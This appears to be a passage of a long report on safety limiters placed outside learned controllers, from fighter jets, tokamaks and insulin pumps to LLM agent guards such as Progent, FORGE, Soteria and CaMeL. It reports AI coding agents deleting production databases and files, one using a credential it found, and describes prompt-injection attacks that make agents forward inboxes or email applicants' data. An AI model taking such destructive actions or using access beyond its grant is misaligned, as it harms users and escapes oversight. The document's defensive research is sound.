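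The correction can also keep a system from finishing its work, even when the system never breaks its safety rule. If a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the controller requests movement straight ahead, the limiter cancels it, and the robot stops in front of the obstacle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that whether such resting points appear depends on both the controller and the barrier function. Some are stable, so the robot returns to them after a small push. When there is an obstacle inside the permitted region, a designer generally can't do better than a single unstable resting point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also analyses systems that circle endlessly or drift away without bound.

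Training the controller with the limiter in place can reduce such problems. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not lower the controller's final performance. Their proof assumes a perfect limiter, which blocks an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The limiter is then part of the controller's environment, so a learning method that works in ordinary environments also works in this one.

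Two limiters were tested on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal past four pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. Before each action, the first limiter simulated whether a learned fallback could still bring the car to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a limiter. With either limiter, the trained car performed at least as well as with the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the car also learned faster with the first limiter, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

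A controller trained without a limiter, or shield, has to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them, which may be acceptable in a simulation but not in a patient. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The car never crashed when trained with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. However, a controller protected by a shield during training may not learn to avoid crashes on its own.

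Whether an outside limit, or shield, guarantees safety depends partly on how the designer scores a request that the shield replaces. If the controller receives the reward for the safe substitute, it has no reason to stop making the unsafe request. A penalty discourages such requests, but Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would eliminate them. In one of their experiments, controllers trained with a penalty also settled on a worse route than the best controller trained without one. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either scoring scheme.

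In the wall example, a controller trained behind the state-dependent limit can earn the highest possible reward by requesting a step of 1 every time, because the limiter always stops it at 10. Its record would contain no crossings, but if an engineer took that as evidence that the limiter was no longer needed and removed it, the controller would cross the wall on the eleventh step.

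## Has the design worked for learned controllers of other machines?

Learned controllers have flown a fighter jet, held plasma in place in fusion experiments, run the cooling of data centres and dosed insulin. The results are mostly good, but operators seldom publish how often a limiter had to act, so it is hard to tell whether the limiters kept the machines safe or were rarely needed.

### A fighter jet with more than 200 limits

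The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controllers. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began letting AI agents fly it. The agents had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. At first, the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent had no reason to avoid a turn that would damage it. The team added such rules before the live flights.

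The aircraft also had its own limiter, a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the computers in 2022 to run machine learning but did not change the trips. According to an older description from the University of Illinois, a variable-stability computer locks out the research controller if there is a problem. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with a person as the trusted controller.

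Keeping the limiter fixed let the team change everything else quickly. According to Aerospace America, engineers often revised the software overnight and uploaded it while the jet was taxiing or airborne. They also swapped in agents from several suppliers. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023, the AI-flown jet began mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other.

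The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That switch is separate from the automatic trips, and Kohler doesn't say how many trips occurred. If there were none, the flights tested the agents more than the limiter. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before slowly improving. A trip therefore has to come early enough to leave room for the recovery.

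The test plan can also keep the aircraft away from situations that the limiter might not handle. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The flights would be in daylight, with only those two aircraft, no adversary and a plan for every scenario. The lead aircraft would keep to reasonable speeds and turns. A limiter would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would watch, ready to take over.

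In April 2026, the agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A on 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that a parallel programme tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its user. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to take control.

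### Limiting g-force, altitude and position

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate series of five X-62A flights in September 2024, which showed which limits a limiter called Guardrails could enforce. A human pilot controlled the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The flights therefore tested the limiter harder than a well-behaved agent would, but they provide no evidence about how a learned controller behaves.

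The team limited g-force with a clamp. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails kept the commanded force between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the clamp's model. A slightly tighter clamp would solve this.

A clamp can't enforce a minimum altitude, because the pilot doesn't command altitude directly and a diving jet can't level off at once. Guardrails instead uses a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin in that prediction, h, determines how much control the backup gets:

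command = (1 − λ) × pilot's request + λ × backup's request, where λ = e^(−βh)

λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 when no margin is left, which gives the backup full control. The constant β determines how near the limit the handover happens. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees a second, while the backup would roll away at 10 degrees a second. With λ at 0.8, the pilot contributes 4 degrees a second towards the area and the backup contributes 8 away from it, so the aircraft rolls away at 4 degrees a second.

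Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some that combined limits on g-force, altitude and position. But when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which took away airspace the pilot could have used safely.

In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the rules covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

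### Voltage limits on fusion experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for fusion. Its control system adjusts the voltage on its magnetic coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in shape and away from the wall. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) introduced a learned controller that commands all the coils, and tested it on a Swiss tokamak. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) presented more accurate versions, tested on the same machine.

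Researchers at the HL-3 tokamak in China limited how fast a learned controller could change the voltage on each of 17 coils to 20 volts per millisecond (*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, 2024). If the last command was 100 volts and the controller requests 180 a millisecond later, the coil gets 120. The only state this limit depends on is the previous command.

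The HL-3 power supply also meant that the current in each coil could cross zero only once. The researchers handled this with a penalty during training instead of a hard limit.

In a tokamak, coil voltages within the permitted range can still put the plasma in the wrong place. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues let a neural network replace the usual shape controller on a US tokamak. Every 250 microseconds, the network produced a command between −10 and +10 for each coil, which set how much of the supply voltage the coil received. A separate, faster loop that steadies the plasma's vertical position could stay on. The team usually gave the network control late in a discharge (one run of the machine), so that a failure wouldn't disrupt other experiments.

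In a three-second test, the plasma was heated more strongly than in the discharge used for training. The network kept the plasma's centre on target, but the coil currents were 15 per cent lower in total. Together with the higher pressure, this made the plasma expand, and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. A limit on voltage couldn't have prevented that, because the plasma's position also depends on its pressure and on the currents already flowing. The team changed how it represented pressure in training, and later versions kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target.

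In the most recent trial, reported in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a learned controller could act only during a scheduled window in each of more than ten discharges. The ordinary controller operated before and after that window, and the power supply also limited the voltage. For seven discharges, the team compared the learned controller's first 100 milliseconds with the ordinary controller's last 100. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven.

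In one of these discharges, the window ran from 550 to 750 milliseconds. At about 650 milliseconds, the plasma current began to fall, which changed how the plasma responded to the coils. The plasma drifted and its oscillations grew, but the network kept control until the window ended. Simplex would have switched controllers based on the plasma's state rather than the elapsed time.

Switching to the ordinary controller sooner might not have helped much, because that controller is an imperfect fallback. In an earlier run of 251 discharges on the same machine, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement caused about 73 of these (77 per cent), so nearly three in ten discharges failed in the way this controller is supposed to prevent.

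### Insulin that is already in the body

An insulin pump can cap each dose, but insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for hours, so doses that are each harmless can add up to a dangerous amount. A cap of 0.5 units every five minutes would still allow 6 units an hour. Some systems therefore also cap "insulin on board", the amount still active in the body. If that cap is 4 units and 3.7 are already active, the next dose can be at most 0.3 units, even if the controller requests more.

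In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) build on a safety layer that caps insulin on board to stop the controller from overreacting. They propose adjusting the cap in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the hours after a meal. A fixed cap that suits the night may be too low after dinner, but a cap that rises after meals can be wrong if the meal is recorded incorrectly.

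The pump can't measure active insulin, so it estimates the amount from past doses and an assumed rate at which the body uses them up. With a fixed cap, a false glucose reading can make the controller choose the wrong dose without affecting this estimate. But if a patient's body uses insulin more slowly than assumed, the cap allows too much. Stopping the pump can't remove insulin already under the skin, so the limit has to act before the total becomes dangerous.

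Small trials have tested neural networks that control insulin delivery in people. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a study in which six adults with type 1 diabetes used one at home for a week. Their blood sugar was in the target range 67.7 per cent of the time and too low 1.6 per cent of the time. In another pilot trial, described in the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a network kept patients' blood sugar in range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for an established algorithm. The network needed a sixth of the computation.

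The six-person study is reassuring largely because the network closely copied an earlier algorithm. When researchers compared the two afterwards, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of what the original would have given, and the two never differed when blood sugar was low. This is useful evidence about this network, but it doesn't show that a limiter could contain a network that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

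A controller that learns its own dosing by trial and error would be a stronger test. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025) combined such a controller with corrections that keep its doses within a safe range, but tested it on simulated patients.

### Google's data centres

Cooling a data centre is slow enough to leave plenty of time for checks. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google ran in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system dropped actions it had low confidence in, checked the best one against the operators' list of constraints, and sent it to the data centre. The local control system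 then checked it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

The local check is the limit outside the controller, because it runs on different equipment and doesn't rely on the cloud software applying the first list correctly. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return from AI control to the ordinary on-site rules at any time.

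At launch, energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than before, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent better. Gamble and Gao write that they confined the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. They don't report how many actions the local system rejected, and their results are now eight years old.

### The six conditions

The table applies the six conditions for a safe and useful limiter to these four kinds of machine.

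| Condition | X-62A | Tokamaks | Insulin pumps | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes pass the limiter | Met, because a trip disconnects the controller | Met for coil voltages | Met for the pump's own doses | Met for actions sent from the cloud |
| Measurable threshold | Met for g-force and altitude, harder for collisions | Partly met, because safe voltages don't ensure a safe position | Partly met, because active insulin is an estimate | Mostly met, because operators can list the constraints |
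| Fast enough | Met if the trip leaves room to recover | Met for limits on voltage | Met for limits on each dose | Met, with five minutes between actions |
| Safe fallback in every state | Mostly met, with a safety pilot on board | Partly met, because the ordinary controller also loses plasmas | Partly met, because stopping can't remove insulin | Mostly met, with on-site rules as a backup |
| Controller can't alter the limiter | Mostly met, with a separate computer | Partly met, because the network can share a control system with the limits | Partly met, because the algorithm often runs in the pump | Mostly met, because the second check is local |
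| Room for useful work | Met | Met within the tested windows | Met | Met, with some savings lost |

The X-62A and the data centres come closest to meeting all six. Both had an established method of running the machine before anyone added a learned controller, and both could return to it. The tokamaks also had an established method, but it was less dependable.

### When the limiter has to see

A fixed output limit is enough when the output itself does the harm. Examples are too much torque for a motor's gears, too many volts per millisecond for a coil, or too much insulin in an hour. The limiter can check these without information about the surroundings. But a torque limit that protects a robot arm's gears doesn't stop the arm from hitting somebody, because that depends on where the person is standing.

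Avoiding a collision requires a model of the surroundings. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a limiter on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network that had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The limiter had to change the aircraft's course to avoid another aircraft, and it needed the other aircraft's position to do so. A simulation provides that position exactly, but on a real machine it often comes from a camera and another neural network.

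A self-driving car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A limiter that brakes fully when a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead will stop the car just in time, whatever the driving software requests.

Now suppose the limiter gets the distance from the same vision network as the driving software, and the network overestimates it by 6 metres. The car starts braking when the pedestrian is really 19 metres away, and hits them at about 35 kilometres an hour. If the network doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, the car doesn't brake. The limiter's formula is correct and the controller can't alter it, but both rely on the same faulty output. This is a common-cause failure, and running the limiter on a separate computer doesn't prevent it.

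An extra 6 metres of margin would cover the error in distance, but no margin would help if a pedestrian were missing from the data. A separate radar that feeds only the limiter would make the controller and the limiter less likely to fail together. But the radar would have its own false alarms, and braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end crash.

### When interventions help or hurt

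*Aero-VPA* (2026), a November study of a learned drone controller, reports how often its limiter intervened, which the other cases don't. The limiter uses a memory of nearby obstacles. Over 180 benchmark missions with one version of the controller, the limiter backed the drone away an average of 0.9 times per mission, nudged it 2 times and held it in place 2.4 times. A rule that keeps the drone clear of obstacles was active for about 13 seconds per mission. The missions were probably simulated, because the study also measures clearance using information that the drone doesn't have.

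On one mission, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the limiter and 19 of 36 with it, so the limiter was doing part of the controller's job. Even with the limiter, the drone completed only 94 of the 180 missions.

Interventions can also make a mission fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested a supervisor that briefly takes over a drone's steering when the drone is at risk of colliding. With an ordinary learned controller, the interruptions caused about 47 per cent of otherwise successful missions to fail. Such a controller carries a memory from one moment to the next, and after an override that memory may no longer match the drone's situation.

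Controllers designed to handle interruptions did better, losing between 24 and 38 per cent in the same test. But one of those designs lost about 47 per cent when the supervisor intervened every time its conditions were met, instead of with some probability. An engineer who adds a limiter to a finished controller therefore has to test the two together, including the seconds after the limiter stops intervening.

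## What limits can be enforced outside a software agent, and how well do they work?

A language model produces only text. It can delete a file or spend money only when another program acts on that text, so a limiter can be placed at several points between the model and the effect.

### From tool call to effect

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a company's customer records. A deletion then takes five steps:

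1. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a database command and the records to delete.
2. The agent framework, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop, reads the call and starts the tool.
3. The tool's code runs on a computer, where the operating system controls its access to files and the network.
4. The tool connects to the database service with a credential, such as a password or key, that belongs to an account.
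5. The service checks what that account may do and deletes the records.

A limiter can sit at any step after the first. A check in the framework, or in a proxy that relays calls between the framework and the tools, can use the tool's name, its arguments and a record of everything the agent did earlier. A check in the operating system can use only the files and network addresses that a program tries to reach, but it also covers programs the agent writes itself. The remote service usually has the least information about the task, but it applies the same permissions however the command reaches it.

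Early checks therefore have more context but are easier to bypass than late ones. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule checker that can run as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent. The proxy can't check tools built into the agent, because their calls never pass through it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor built into the framework, which has a similar gap. Code that writes directly to a network connection, without using the libraries FORGE monitors, is not checked.

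Shell access widens this gap because it lets an agent run any command through one tool. A rule on the "delete file" tool does not stop a script that deletes files.

### A precedent in stock trading

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before language models existed. Customers' trading programs could send orders to an exchange in milliseconds, sometimes under the broker's identity but without passing through the broker's systems. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

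In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended this practice. A broker must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price or size looks wrong. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. There are narrow exceptions for sharing the controls with another registered broker.

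The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) includes an example of why checking afterwards is too late. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If no one notices for two minutes, it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in a similar way on 1 August 2012, when the rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that had been out of use since 2003, and the new orders happened to activate it. Knight had moved the function that counted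 completed shares in 2005, so the old code kept sending smaller orders after a customer's order had been filled.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

Knight had limits, but most of its checks for erroneous orders came before the router, so they covered the 212 good orders but not the millions of bad ones the router sent out. A price check inside the router didn't apply to orders that, like those 212, arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to spot breaches on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind in heavy trading.

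The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost around $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already at the exchanges could still have gone through.

Knight also had no prepared fallback. Its engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running the old code too.

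Brokers still get these limits wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, excluded some order types from the checks, or let a trading venue set financial limits for them.

### Limits in use on agents

Most of the limits available for software agents are also older than the agents.

Spending and rate caps limit how much an agent can do in a given time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's work at that speed, about 466 files a second. If the computer had allowed 100 deletions a minute and held the rest for approval, the developer would have lost 100 files.

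Credentials restrict what an agent can do at a remote service. With a read-only credential, an agent can look up records but not change them. A scoped credential works only for certain data or certain actions.

A sandbox uses the operating system to confine a program to chosen folders or network addresses. It has to check where a file actually is, because if it checked only the path, a junction (a link that makes one folder appear inside another) could lead from a permitted folder to a forbidden one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to such links.

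Sandboxes also don't check what the data means. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent in a sandbox that permits email can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. Blocking email would prevent this but would also stop the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

An allowlist blocks every tool, command, website or recipient that isn't on it, but the agent can still do whatever harm the most dangerous permitted entry allows. The list resembles the short menu of stimulation programs that Zamora and colleagues gave their motion algorithm.

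Required human approval holds an action until a person accepts it, so the reviewer doesn't have to react quickly. But reviewers can stop paying attention if they get too many requests, much as the Therac-25's operators got used to dismissing its frequent error codes.

Finally, a program can check every call against written rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says most defences that come with today's agents work this way, and warns that calls that each look ordinary can form a harmful sequence.

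### Agents that deleted databases

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live production database of a startup called PocketOS, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus, was working on a routine task when it found a key in the company's code that gave it access to the database.

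A scoped credential without permission to delete databases would have stopped this, because the service would have refused the command regardless of why the agent sent it. Restricting only the agent's own credential would not have helped, because the agent used another one that it found. Every key an agent can access has to be limited or moved out of its reach. A network sandbox that blocked the production database's address would also have worked. The backups needed a separate account, because a single key that can delete both the data and its backup makes a common-cause failure possible.

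Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar loss in July. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about the harm unrestricted permissions can cause. If the agent's credential had worked only for the test database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

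These accounts are much less detailed than the SEC's order on Knight, and some details, such as the type of key at PocketOS, are uncertain. Still, the pattern seems common. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, although Cyera sells data security products and has an interest in a high count.

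### A 200-dollar cap

Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card for office furniture and caps each purchase at $200, with no daily limit. The cap blocks a $2,000 desk. But if a fault makes the agent order the same $190 chair 50 times, every purchase goes through, and the company spends $9,500.

This is the same weakness as a cap on each insulin dose without one on the total. The fix is a limit that depends on earlier spending. If S is the amount already spent today and D is the daily limit, a purchase of x dollars passes only if:

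x ≤ min(200, D − S)

With D = 500, the first two chairs bring S to $380. Only $120 remains, so the card declines the third. It can't clamp the order to $120 instead, because chairs are only sold whole.

S is easy to get wrong. Suppose S is $300 and the agent sends two $190 orders at the same moment. If the payment service updates S only when a payment completes, it checks both orders against the same remaining $200. Both pass, and S reaches $680. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the money when it approves an order. Knight's position limits had the same flaw because they left out outstanding orders.

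A $500 daily limit that resets at midnight lets the agent spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The count also has to cover every card the agent can use, because three cards with separate counts would allow $1,500. The payment service should keep the count, because an agent that can edit its own spending record can lower the total.

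Even the corrected limit allows $15,000 in a 30-day month, so the company may want a monthly cap as well.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies more detailed rules to each call, using a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son goes through, while one to a new colleague with the same first name waits for approval.

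A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. The last option is not an outside limit, because it relies on the same kind of component that the rule is supposed to constrain.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's rules on an agent that controls a robot arm. Without the rules, the agent carried out between 15 and 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, such as fire and breakage. With them, it carried out none, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The rules also caught over 90 per cent of the risky programs from an agent that writes and runs code.

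The researchers wrote these rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the system enforces a rule once somebody has thought of it. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code. For the robot, 96 per cent of what its rules blocked was hazardous, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

### Progent: permissions that only shrink

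Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. For each call, the program checks the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules. It blocks any call that matches neither and returns an error message so the agent can try another way.

Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

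1. A language model reads the request and writes the first set of rules, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name.
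4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the present rules P allow and P′ is the proposed replacement, the change takes effect automatically only when:

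A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow anything the old rules blocked. Shi and colleagues prove from this that an agent's permissions can never grow without approval. An organisation can add fixed rules that override those for a particular task, much as the manufacturer's hard stop overrides the clinician's in Moffitt and colleagues' stimulator.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.9 per cent of runs without a defence and in 1.0 per cent with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On ASB, another benchmark, the attack rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

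In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore reflects how well a language model writes rules, and the proof contributed nothing to it. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of changes were expansions, so the reviewer would not have to approve them often.

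*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing rules by hand is error-prone. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so an injected instruction could still make the agent give the user false information.

### Rules that take account of history

The safety of some calls depends on what came before them. FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with links showing which ones may have influenced which. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One rule blocks any call that would send something outside the organisation if the graph links that call to both untrusted content and confidential data. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites other researchers who call much the same combination a "lethal trifecta".

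Influence passes along the links. If an agent reads a stranger's document, writes a note about it and then drafts an email from the note, the email counts as influenced by the stranger. Datalog suits such chains because its rules can refer to themselves and its evaluation always finishes with a definite answer.

Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts in the graph are accurate. The median check takes less than a millisecond, so speed is not a problem.

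FORGE's effect on task completion depends on what its rules are for. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time against an agent that already repeated the user's request as a defence, and adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Stricter rules, which blocked important calls whenever untrusted content was present, reduced that share to 33.2 per cent. But in simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. The airline's rules describe the correct procedure, so a refusal probably steers the agent towards the right answer, while a security rule may block something the user needs.

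*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this cost by checking a plan before the agent acts. A language model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls, and a theorem prover tests it against the rules. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has been flown. If the plan skips that step, the prover rejects it and the model tries again, up to a set number of times. While the agent works, a separate monitor checks each call against the rules and the full history. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed.

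A plan can also require actions. A monitor can stop an agent from overwriting a file it has not read, but it can't make the agent read the file back afterwards to confirm the change. Soteria requires that step in the plan and checks for it when the agent finishes. The pacemaker enforcer could act more directly by delivering the missing pulse itself.

With the monitor in place, the agents broke no rules over 207 tasks with each of four models. With AgentSpec, 46.5 to 93 per cent of tasks were free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. One would expect zero violations with the monitor, however, since it enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count them. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 rules.

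The monitor accounts for the perfect score. With verified plans but no monitor, agents in the airline tests still broke rules 12 times using one model and 22 times using another. The plans help agents finish their work. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks, compared with 64 per cent without any safeguard, at two and a half times the cost. On long computer tasks, it completed 18.6 per cent with Soteria and 30.2 per cent without, though most of the extra completions without Soteria had broken a rule.

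### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL defends against prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no access to tools, handles untrusted material such as emails and returns the result as data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply rules before each call.

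An injected instruction can influence which branch of the program runs, if the program has branches, but it can't add a new action. Untrusted data could still end up in the wrong part of a permitted action, so the interpreter also needs rules about data.

The guarantee breaks when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated this text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, so its program included an extra step that sent the email.

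They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into trusted instructions and a separate package of data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks a request if its instructions depend on anything from a tool.

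On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these defences, but perhaps only because the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

CaMeL makes agents less capable because they have to write the program before they know what the tools will return. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

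### Comparing the results

| System | Test | Harm or attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Robot arm | 15–79% in nine hazard categories, then 0% | 59%, then 54% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, with the request repeated | 14.1%, then 0.9% | 83.7%, then 62.5% |
| Soteria | Airline service, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 violations, then none | 64%, then 88% |
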